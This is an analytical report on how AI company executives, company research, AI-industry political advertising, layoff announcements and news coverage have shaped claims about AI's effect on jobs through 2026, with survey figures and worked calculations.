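On 7 December 2026, two outlets reported remarks in which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei linked jobs to the AI race with China. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), he said that employment risks might limit how fast AI is deployed in the United States, but opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI if the pause were global, verifiable and included China. In January he had doubted that such a condition could be met, writing that he could not see how anyone would convince authoritarian countries to stop, because there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

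The date by which he expects the job losses has also moved. In May 2025 he gave a range of one to five years, which ends in May 2030. The same range in the June 2026 interview ends in mid-2031, and five years from Puri's article ends in November 2031. The predicted loss also became vaguer, going from half of entry-level jobs to large or growing numbers of them, though that may be the journalists' wording. A forecast can't be proven wrong if its deadline keeps moving, so he should be judged on the May 2025 version.

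### Altman and the other executives

Sam Altman changed his forecast as well as his emphasis. He had long predicted huge changes in the workforce. In a video interview at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's conference in May 2026, he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). Soon afterwards he told CNBC that the industry had underestimated how far it could keep people at the centre of things, and that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most.

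In *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 6 July 2026, Bindley (2026) wrote that technology chiefs had sounded more optimistic for about a month. Most of the statements below come from her article and from Mousicos. Jensen Huang's is from Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense*.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Kind of message |
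|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon | AI will reduce Amazon's head count in the coming years | Warning |
| February 2026 | Jassy | AI has the potential to create jobs | Reassurance |
| February 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft | AI will fully automate the tasks of white-collar work within 12 to 18 months | Warning |
| May 2026 | Altman | The industry was "pretty wrong" about social and economic effects | Reassurance |
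| June 2026 | Suleyman | AI will help white-collar workers complete tasks, not replace their roles | Aid to workers |
| June 2026 | Bezos | AI could lead to a labour shortage | Reassurance |
| June 2026 (article) | Huang | Talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense" | Reassurance |
| Mid-2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | There should be more jobs if firms raise people's productivity faster than they automate | Aid to workers |

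Fewer company leaders changed their minds about AI and jobs than the headlines suggest. Bezos had predicted for some time that AI would create jobs, and Huang has been dismissing fears of mass job loss. Jassy became optimistic three months before Altman did.

Suleyman presented his June remark as a clarification. AI can indeed take over many of a person's tasks without ending their job. But in February he forecast that AI would fully automate the tasks, and it is hard to see what an accountant's role would then consist of. The forecast period ends between February and August 2027, so people will soon be able to check the forecast.

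Zuckerberg's claim is conditional, and he introduced it with "in theory". Meta had started laying off 8,000 workers in May. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs after Jassy's 2025 announcement, but attributed the cuts to removing layers of management and reviving its culture, not to AI.

Bezos also told CNBC in May that people were afraid because "all these smart people keep saying that". If he is right, fewer warnings should lead to less fear. Surveys and experiments can test this explanation, which does not follow from the employment figures.

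To show that the shift went beyond technology companies, Bindley cites a survey by EY-Parthenon, the strategy arm of the consulting firm EY. She reports that the share of chief executives who expected AI investments to cause significant reductions in head count fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026. Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* gives the same percentages for a survey of 1,200 chief executives in 21 countries, but it describes the expected effect as a reduction in hiring and dates the earlier figure to 2024. EY's own release on the Australian results, *Australian CEOs prioritise reskilling over job cuts as AI adoption accelerates* (2026), uses "job cuts" in its headline and "hiring cuts" in its text.

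The wording of the question matters because AI seems so far to have affected young people mostly through hiring. In the first year, a chief executive who freezes recruitment without dismissing anyone might say that AI has affected hiring but not head count.

Expectations differ across other surveys of business leaders. KPMG, another consultancy, found that 9 percent of chief executives of large US companies planned to cut jobs because of AI in 2026, while 55 percent expected to hire more, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce head count at their organisations over the following year, but a year later only 14 percent reported that it had. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 39 percent now expect a reduction in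 the next year. If they overestimate by the same ratio, about 17 percent will report one.

McKinsey's respondents forecast more cuts even though their earlier forecasts had not come true, while EY's chief executives were becoming calmer. All three consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, and none of the surveys focuses on leaders of AI companies.

### Explanations for the change of tone

The most charitable explanation is that executives responded to new data. David Autor suggested to The Wall Street Journal that they "may have noticed" that the labour market was not changing as fast as they had expected, and Altman's own account fits this. In August Erik Brynjolfsson also saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" (Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), quoting The Washington Post).

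The timing fits less well, because the absence of mass job loss was no news in May 2026. Amodei had acknowledged it in January while predicting the opposite for later. For his forecast in particular, the data should have changed very little. Suppose that someone in May 2025 gave the forecast a 50 percent chance of being right, and thought that, if it was right, the crisis could arrive with equal likelihood at any point between one and five years later. That window opened only in May 2026, so a calm labour market until then should not have moved her at all. By early December six of the 48 months had passed. If the forecast is right, there was an 87.5 percent chance of seeing no crisis by now, and her confidence should fall to:

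0.5 × 0.875 ÷ (0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

Real job losses would build up gradually, so early signs should count for more than they do in this calculation. But the clearest early sign, weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, supports the warning. Altman's case differs because he had expected visible effects by now and had not seen them.

Executives also learned more about how AI performs inside companies. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said in 2025 that AI would replace half of all US white-collar workers. Ford has since hired several hundred engineers, citing concerns about the quality of work it had automated. A fifth of US executives surveyed by the consulting firm Emergn said the reports they get on AI projects are more positive than the facts support.

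A second explanation for the softer tone is that AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) cites a Business Insider article that links the tone to the planned offerings, and Tech Brew called the timing "convenient". This explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia, which have been public for many years.

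It is also unclear whether a share sale should push an executive to play up job losses or play them down. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) describes investors who want proof that spending on AI pays off, and employees who don't want to hear that their bosses are thinking of replacing them. To investors, a forecast of mass automation implies sales. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was telling investors that the savings were real when he said that AI had helped cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads".

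In the registration statement for its share sale, Anthropic values the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, and describes the near-term opportunity as making those workers more productive. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, infers that Anthropic expects its technology to be able to do virtually all of this work. Anthropic does not go that far in the passage, and it describes AI as an aid to workers. But a company that wants only to sell tools to workers has less reason to measure its market by the value of everything they produce.

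Public hostility is a third possible reason for the softer message, and it does apply to the whole industry. In a poll by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, 77 percent of technology founders wanted the United States to speed up AI development as much as it could, compared with about half of Republicans and some 30 percent of Democrats. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies leadership at the Wharton School, told Bindley that there was "a political component", since the companies want to build data centres and face possible regulation. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that people in the industry had come to see the backlash as a "PR problem" that called for "better marketing". He rejected this view and said that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. His account shows that insiders were discussing the backlash in those terms, but not that any particular executive softened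 his message because of it.

AI companies also have customers to consider. Staff at a bank that buys AI will read what the seller says about them, and Amodei made his most optimistic remarks at an event about financial services. Autor's second suggestion was that executives realised it was "bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy".

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that fear of mass unemployment benefits AI sellers and low-wage employers. He gives three reasons to question the job-killer story. Having machines take over dull or dangerous work is not bad in itself. Studies show that jobs mostly change rather than suddenly disappear, with a few becoming lucrative and many becoming worse paid. And the story obscures who is responsible, because managers, not AI, decide to cut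 jobs.

Parts of the paper now look wrong, including its claim that language models only recombine the texts they learned from, but its point about responsibility does not depend on that. The point also applies to reassurances, because an executive who says that the economy will create new jobs leaves out the people who would have to create them. Amodei said in May that companies have a choice, but within five weeks, in June, he said that job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

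Rehak and Autor could both be right if they are thinking of different audiences. Fear may help sell AI to employers who worry about falling behind, but turn the voters who decide whether a data centre gets built against the seller. If so, sellers would warn while they mainly sought buyers and investors, and reassure once they needed public consent. This fits the order of events, but so does the explanation based on new data, and Rehak offers no measurements of wages or sales that would distinguish the two explanations.

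Amodei says he wants to prepare governments, which explains why he kept warning about job losses but not why others stopped. In support of that motive, he has proposed taxes that could fall on his own company, and Anthropic has promised substantial financial backing for its policy framework on job displacement. He has also given a self-interested reason for such taxes, telling billionaires in January that if they did not support a good version they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". That makes the proposals less of a sacrifice, but he would have little reason to make them if he thought job loss unlikely.

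### Changed belief or changed message

An executive who has changed his mind about AI and jobs should give the same forecast to everyone. If he tells the public that AI will assist workers while his sales staff promise customers smaller payrolls, he has probably changed only the message. Researchers could compare interviews with earnings calls, sales material and share-offering documents from the same quarter. Share-offering documents are especially useful because companies can be sued for misleading investors.

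He should also be able to name the evidence that changed his mind and accept evidence against his view. Altman named his evidence when he pointed to the entry-level jobs that had survived. A stronger sign would be a new forecast with a number and a date, as easy to check as Amodei's from 2025. The gap in young people's employment has widened since Brynjolfsson and his colleagues first measured it, so anyone who bases their optimism on the data needs to explain why.

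Companies' actions also matter, but they are easy to misread. Ford's hiring is consistent with its explanation that automated work had fallen short. Meta's layoffs do not necessarily contradict Zuckerberg's optimism. Bindley reports that some layoffs in the industry are meant to free money for AI spending, and a company can lay people off to pay for AI without believing that AI can do their work.

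By these measures, Amodei's belief appears not to have changed much, because his January essay already contained what he said in May. His own head of economics also publicly reported finding no significant effect on the labour market, which is hard to reconcile with a tightly managed message. Altman shows some signs of having really changed his mind, though he also had a commercial reason to say so. Suleyman's and Jassy's public statements are too brief to show whether their beliefs changed. Internal forecasts, and the advice communications staff gave before May 2026, would be better evidence than any speech if a court or legislative committee obtained them.

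## Company research, political advertising and layoff announcements

Most people will never read an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They are more likely to see companies' claims about AI and work in a chart of occupations exposed to AI, a campaign advert or a news report that a firm has replaced staff with software. Charts and layoff notices look less like opinion than speeches do, so they may persuade people who would discount a chief executive's views.

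### What the companies' data measure

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues drew on data about what people ask Claude, which Anthropic publishes in its Economic Index. Software sorts the conversations by occupational task. Economists can then use O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each job involves, to see how many of an occupation's tasks people already bring to Claude. In March 2026 two of the company's economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, used data on Claude usage to build a new measure of exposure to AI. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, measured exposure was much lower than theory predicted. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, had almost none.

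The older method estimates what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. OpenAI researchers helped establish it in their 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, in which human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Usage data are an improvement because they record real behaviour. But a question about a rental contract may come from a lawyer, a tenant or a law student, and the data leave out whatever people ask rival systems. They also can't show whether anyone used the answer, or whether an employer then hired fewer people.

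*AI & Jobs*, by the US advocacy group TechEquity, reviews 28 of the studies that news and opinion articles cite most. By its count, 13 find that AI is causing or will cause significant job losses, 13 find the effect unclear, and two predict that new jobs will make up for any losses. The studies draw on government statistics, corporate data on hiring and firing, and AI companies' usage data, and some of the most cited use only the usage data. In more than half of the 13 job-loss studies, researchers had an AI model judge which tasks AI can do. Sometimes this was the tool whose abilities they were evaluating, as when Claude analysed conversations with Claude.

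TechEquity points out that an exposure score predicts job losses only if whoever assigns it understands the work, the job is just a list of separate tasks, and employers actually replace people whose tasks AI can do. The last assumption is the weakest, because a firm whose sales grow may keep all its workers. The review's job-loss category is flawed because it combines studies that measure losses with studies that forecast them. TechEquity also tells readers that they are less likely to have seen the cautious studies in a headline, which is odd, since it chose all 28 studies because the press often cites them.

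Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, came closer to the argument from history in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Technology is routinely a net creator of jobs," he said, according to MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs*. He said the personal computer had removed 3.5 million American jobs and created 19 million, figures that come from research by his Google colleague James Manyika. The 19 million include jobs in analytics, so the total depends on how many of those jobs are credited to the computer. Curto Millet also thought AI would transform most jobs "probably faster than we realize", which makes the computer a less reassuring precedent.

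### An economist who contradicted his chief executive

McCrory published a long essay on X in July 2026 that drew on 18 months of Anthropic's research. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory concluded that AI had not significantly affected the US labour market. He compared unemployment among people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers automate with Claude to unemployment among people in less exposed jobs. Government data showed that unemployment had not worsened for the exposed group relative to the other. Across the economy there was roughly one vacancy for each unemployed person. McCrory attributed AI's limited effect to its "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Claude did not handle every task in any job listed in O*NET, and people who knew their field got better results from it. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year.

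His forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could still be right. For that, unemployment would have to climb from about 4 percent to at least 10 percent in the 34 months between those dates. So far it has fallen, from 4.2 percent in June to 4 percent in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and unemployment can fall in a weak month if people stop looking for work.

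McCrory's result also depends on how well the usage data separate exposed workers from the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has raised unemployment by 2 percentage points in exposed jobs and not at all in others, but the data misclassify a fifth of each group. Unemployment would then appear to rise by 1.6 points in the group labelled exposed and 0.4 points in the other, so the measured gap would be 1.2 points instead of 2. Such errors make the harm look smaller even if the economist is honest.

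The comparison is also a poor measure of AI's effect on people who have never had a job. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the data. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people had softened in highly exposed roles. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that AI could be causing damage that national totals hide. It reports that unemployment among new graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, and says AI may be part of the reason.

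A month before McCrory's essay, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* that sounds much more like Amodei. The framework warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labour and sorts possible government responses by how high unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Anthropic's name for it | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Baseline economy | Savings accounts for all, which could hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that retain workers |
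| About 10 percent | Recession-level disruption | Longer unemployment insurance; help for the hardest-hit industries; rules that slow the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Transformative disruption | Lasting income support; possibly new taxes on AI use and a universal basic income |

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar and governments measure it regularly. But it is poor at detecting the kind of harm the data currently suggest. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 7 percent of the labour force, a rise of 10 points in their unemployment rate adds only 0.7 points to the national figure. The framework also advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income.

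Some of the proposals would help Anthropic, such as a tax credit for firms that retain staff while they adopt AI, which would also make AI cheaper to adopt. Others would cost it money, including the levies on AI use and a requirement that AI companies report on how customers deploy their products. In June, Anthropic also committed $200 million to a research fund and $150 million to a programme called Claude Corps. Digital Applied observes that Anthropic is now paying for research into the disruption its own models drive.

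Independent economists already rely on Anthropic's data, and some will soon rely on its funding. McCrory's essay is good evidence that company researchers don't simply find whatever their chief executive has been saying. It is weaker evidence that commercial interests have no influence, because it is convenient for a company to find that its product has not put people out of work. A more demanding test would be for Anthropic to publish a study showing that the customers that use its products most cut more jobs than similar firms, if that were true. Outsiders can't do such a study without the company's customer records. McCrory's comparison still deserves more trust than a typical usage study because its unemployment figures came from the government. Anyone can recalculate those figures, though not the exposure scores.

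### Political adverts that rarely mention AI

In the 2026 US midterm elections, two rival networks funded by people and companies in the AI industry spent heavily on political advertising. Both used super PACs, political action committees that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them independently of candidates.

The larger network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national rulebook. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders. OpenAI itself is not among these donors. The network gave $20 million each to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American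 Mission, which addresses Republicans.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* adds that Amodei personally gave $1 million and that many Anthropic staff also contributed.

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections. Yet by Koltai's figures, Public First Action has passed about $24.3 million to three super PACs. Both can be true if the condition covers only part of the $40 million, or if other donors supplied the election money. Voters can't check, because this kind of nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

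Very little of the candidate advertising is about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the adverts often do not mention it. Leading the Future funded one advert praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticised President Trump depending on the audience. A Los Angeles Times article carried by ArcaMax also reports that both networks have largely avoided adverts that mention AI.

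The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future ran its first candidate adverts in congressional races in Texas and New York, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. In New York, its network opposed Alex Bores, a candidate who had co-sponsored a state law requiring AI companies to report safety incidents. An early advert against him, quoted in NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), carried by KERA News, claimed that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

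Explicit claims about AI and jobs come mostly from Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future. At its launch, the network's leaders promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Build American AI's adverts asked people to give their contact details to help the industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that these adverts had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026 and brought in most of the 500,000 people the group calls grassroots supporters, at roughly a dollar each.

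The phrase "Keep jobs here at home" contains no forecast of how many jobs AI will create or remove, though it sounds reassuring. It presents China, and politicians who might hold the industry back, as the threat instead of AI. Someone could accept all of this and still expect to lose her job to a chatbot. Build American AI's campaign promoted AI's benefits for workers while also stressing one AI danger, China's technological rise. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes a WIRED article reporting that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present that rise as a threat.

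Leading the Future has also published its own online survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 52 percent expected AI to have a positive impact and 36 percent a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. Voters who expect AI to improve medicine but reduce jobs could still give the positive answer.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, who came second. By late October, only 5 percent of direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data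 Center Darline."

Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. That would explain why the adverts left out AI and why the networks preferred safe seats, but a lobby may also back safe candidates because it wants friends in the next Congress. Election results do not show whether the adverts persuaded anyone, because the networks chose their races and candidates can lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

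An advert that never mentions AI can hardly change how worried people are about it, so most of this money probably had little direct effect on public views of AI risk. It may have had more effect on politicians. Molly White, who runs the spending tracker, told NPR that one of the super PACs' major aims is to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation. Build American AI has about $50 million in cash and plans to promote data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. That campaign will be harder to run without mentioning AI.

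### Why a company might blame AI for layoffs

A company that cuts jobs chooses which reason to give. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million, a wage bill of $50 million and other costs of $40 million, for a profit of $10 million. It then cuts its wage bill by a tenth. If software costing $1 million a year does the work instead, profit rises to $14 million. If the firm made the cut because sales fell by a tenth, and its other costs stay the same, profit falls to $5 million. Investors see the same layoff in both cases, so a firm with falling sales has a good reason to attribute its layoffs to AI.

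AI washing means attributing layoffs to AI when they had other causes. TechEquity says that many companies that blamed AI for layoffs were correcting for overhiring during the pandemic or sending a signal to investors. It says their earnings calls and financial filings show this, often from the same quarter in which executives cited AI to journalists. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) argues that technology leaders' predictions of mass job losses helped employers in other industries justify layoffs.

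When a company says it cut jobs "because of AI", it can mean several things, so it is often hard to tell whether the explanation is false. AI may already do the work, or managers may expect that it soon will. The company may also be freeing money to spend on AI, as some technology companies are.

The best-known count of announced layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026 employers announced 75,321 cuts, the most for that month since 2022, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 cuts, or 28 percent, to AI and a third to market and economic conditions. The AI figures come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an account of the same report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. It also gives an AI total of 142,393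 for the first eleven months, up 160 percent on a year earlier, which implies about 54,800 in the same period of 2025.

| January to November | Cuts attributed to AI | All other cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 54,800 | about 1,116,000 | 4.7 percent |
| 2026 | 142,393 | 550,117 | 20.6 percent |

AI's share of announced cuts more than quadrupled, but the number of cuts attributed to AI grew only 2.6-fold. The rest of the increase in share came from a halving of all other cuts, partly because government cuts fell by 92 percent. A headline about AI's share can therefore make the job market seem to be getting worse in a year when employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts. Even if AI caused all 142,393 cuts attributed to it, they would equal about 0.09 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States, so the count does not contradict McCrory's finding.

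The monthly figures also vary widely. AI-attributed cuts in November were more than 16 times those in October, when they could have made up only about 3 percent of all cuts. AI did not become that much more capable in a month, but a few large companies can cause such a jump by announcing plans at the same time. The count covers planned cuts, some of which are spread over years.

In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, which CFi.CN reports it plans to do through automation. If 7 percent of those workers left each year and the company replaced none of them, the workforce would shrink by a quarter in four years without layoffs. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts announced layoffs, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were tying "AI and automation" to long-term plans, according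 to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Factory automation is much older than language models, but people who hear "AI layoffs" are more likely to think of chatbots than factory machines.

One way to judge such claims is by how specific they are. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) compares an earlier running total with labour data that do not support it, and reports advice from Challenger's firm and the labour-market data company Lightcast that a plan must name the work that AI changes. By that standard, Procter & Gamble did better than a company that only mentions efficiency, because it named a part of the business and a date. Naming the work lets outsiders check the claim, though it does not prove that a machine can do the work.

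The count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too low. It misses employers who stop recruiting graduates without announcing layoffs, and hiring is where economists have found the clearest signs of an effect. Firms may prefer not to mention AI now that many voters dislike it.

Amazon's layoffs show how hard it is to tell whether AI contributed to job cuts. After its chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecast a smaller head count, the company attributed 16,000 job cuts to management layers and culture. That explanation may be true, since Jassy's forecast was about the future and large companies do accumulate managers. It may also be incomplete, if Amazon expected AI to help the remaining staff handle the work or wanted to free up money to spend on AI.

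Amazon did not blame AI for these cuts, so this is not AI washing. Even so, someone who remembered the forecast and then heard the number of cuts would reasonably connect the two. Better evidence of AI's role would be which jobs Amazon cut and whether it refilled them. If the aim was fewer layers of management, the remaining managers should each have more people reporting to them. If AI took over the work, the affected teams should be producing as much as before with fewer people.

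## How news and social media carry company claims about AI and jobs

Most people hear about an executive's forecast or a company's layoffs through a news story or a social media post. A journalist can repeat the company's claim, balance it with other views, or reverse it by building the story around doubts. One headline can do more than one of these. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) gives the example of a January 2025 headline in the Danish daily Politiken that combined a promise that AI would create more jobs than it removed with a statement that people weren't qualified for them. Most content analyses of AI news have covered the technology in general, so they are only an indirect guide to how journalists treat claims about jobs.

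### The claim that industry leads the debate

The usual source for the claim that industry dominates AI news coverage is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The study combined counting with close reading to analyse eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets, which Brennen lists as the Telegraph, Mail Online (with the Daily Mail), the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of Wired. Nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

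The institute has described the study's best-known figure, 33 percent, in two ways. Its press release gives it as the share of articles based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. A later commentary, the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as industry's share of all the sources identified. An article that quotes one executive and four critics could count fully towards the first figure, but only one of its five sources would count towards the second. The commentary's version is probably right, because the press release puts industry sources at nearly twice the number from academia, and the Reuters Institute's *Academic Sourcing in News Coverage of AI* (2019) puts academics at around 17 percent of sources. On that reading, industry was the largest group of sources, but two-thirds came from elsewhere.

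In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) studied articles on AI and automation in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. Software sorted 10,089 articles into ten topics based on which words tended to occur together. Work was the most prominent topic over the whole period, peaking at 383 articles in 2016. The researchers then read 1,039 of the articles and grouped the interpretations they found into ten frames, from utopian to dystopian. Optimistic frames were more common than pessimistic ones.

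Articles about work ranged from utopian to dystopian in how they framed AI. Many presented it as a "helping hand", a tool that assists people. Others used the frame that Cools and colleagues call "Frankenstein's monster", in which machines take people's jobs or freedom. But their most utopian frame, "gate to heaven", also includes the prediction that people will no longer need to work. A forecast that machines will do all the work can therefore be utopian or dystopian, depending on whether the writer expects people without jobs to be free or poor. This means the number of optimistic articles doesn't show how many present jobs as safe.

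The trend over time is also uncertain. Cools and colleagues found that coverage was more dystopian until the end of the 1990s and more utopian afterwards. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an analysis of The New York Times from 1986 to 2016 that found nearly the opposite, a shift from largely optimistic to more critical coverage. The studies differ in their search terms, newspapers and ways of measuring tone. If the direction of the trend depends on such choices, it is weak evidence that newspapers became friendlier or more hostile to company claims.

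### Who speaks

Zai and colleagues recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI in eight newspapers, one quality paper and one tabloid from each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. The articles date from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, ending two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eleven trained coders read 2,594 articles and kept the 1,588 that interpreted AI. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent.

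Zai and colleagues expected business people to dominate, but concluded that they did not. Excluding journalists, business people account for 36 percent of the interpretations, scientists for 31 percent and politicians for 9 percent. Industry's share is almost the same as the 33 percent the Reuters Institute found in Britain, while scientists have nearly twice the share that academics had there. The comparison is rough because one study counted sources and the other counted statements.

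The large share for journalists doesn't prove that they were independent of companies, because a reporter who paraphrases a press release may appear in the data as the speaker. When journalists interpreted AI's economic consequences, 79 percent of their statements were positive, compared with 86 percent for business people and 56 percent for interest groups, ordinary citizens and experts who were not scientists. On economic questions, journalists' views were therefore closer to those of business people than to those of the public and its advocates, though journalists may have reached them on their own.

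The coding scheme groups job loss with economic dependence on other countries, such as China. That category contains 202 of the 6,841 statements about AI collected from these newspapers, so at most 3 percent of them were about job loss.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines whether companies' claims go unanswered in the news. The study covers 208 articles in which AI was a central topic, published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article by hand on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated and whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. University researchers developing the product counted as having a stake, as did the companies selling it.

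| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71 percent | 21 percent |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46 percent | 32 percent |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12 percent | 71 percent |

Articles thus seem most likely to repeat company claims when they quote only a company or developer. But the table does not prove that the choice of sources caused the tone, since a reporter writing about a harmful product will look for critics and one covering a product launch will call the company. Even among articles that quoted only people with a stake, about a fifth focused mainly on drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism. The share was 38 percent at The New York Times and 7 percent at The Wall Street Journal.

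Across the whole sample of American press coverage that year, 46 percent of articles stressed the benefits of AI and 37 percent stressed the costs. This favourable balance depended on one business newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles. Without it, 34 percent stressed benefits and 46 percent stressed costs.

Grand claims about AI's future were rare and usually filled only a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry. More articles said AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Some presented slow progress as good news because it preserved jobs. This reassurance, which executives don't usually give, depends on AI being worse than its makers had claimed. Fear of massive job losses appeared in only five of the 208 articles.

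The two studies also seem to disagree about politicians, but they measured different things. Zai and colleagues coded what each speaker said and found politicians mostly positive about AI. Vicsek and colleagues coded each article as a whole and found that 63 percent of those quoting politicians or government sources stressed costs. If a minister praised AI in a story about the need to regulate it, Zai and colleagues would code the minister as positive, while Vicsek and colleagues would code the story as negative.

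### Coverage after ChatGPT

Coverage of AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT but also tension and uncertainty. All three papers often described AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as unknown. Magalhães argues that journalists who present AI as inevitable serve the interests of large technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

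His criticism applies to warnings about jobs as much as to reassurances. People who predict mass unemployment and people who predict new jobs can both assume that firms will adopt AI as fast as they can. A newspaper could print both forecasts, call its coverage balanced, and never quote anyone who thinks that employers or governments might decide otherwise. The university's summary describes themes but does not give the number of articles that contained them, so it is better evidence that the idea was present than that it dominated.

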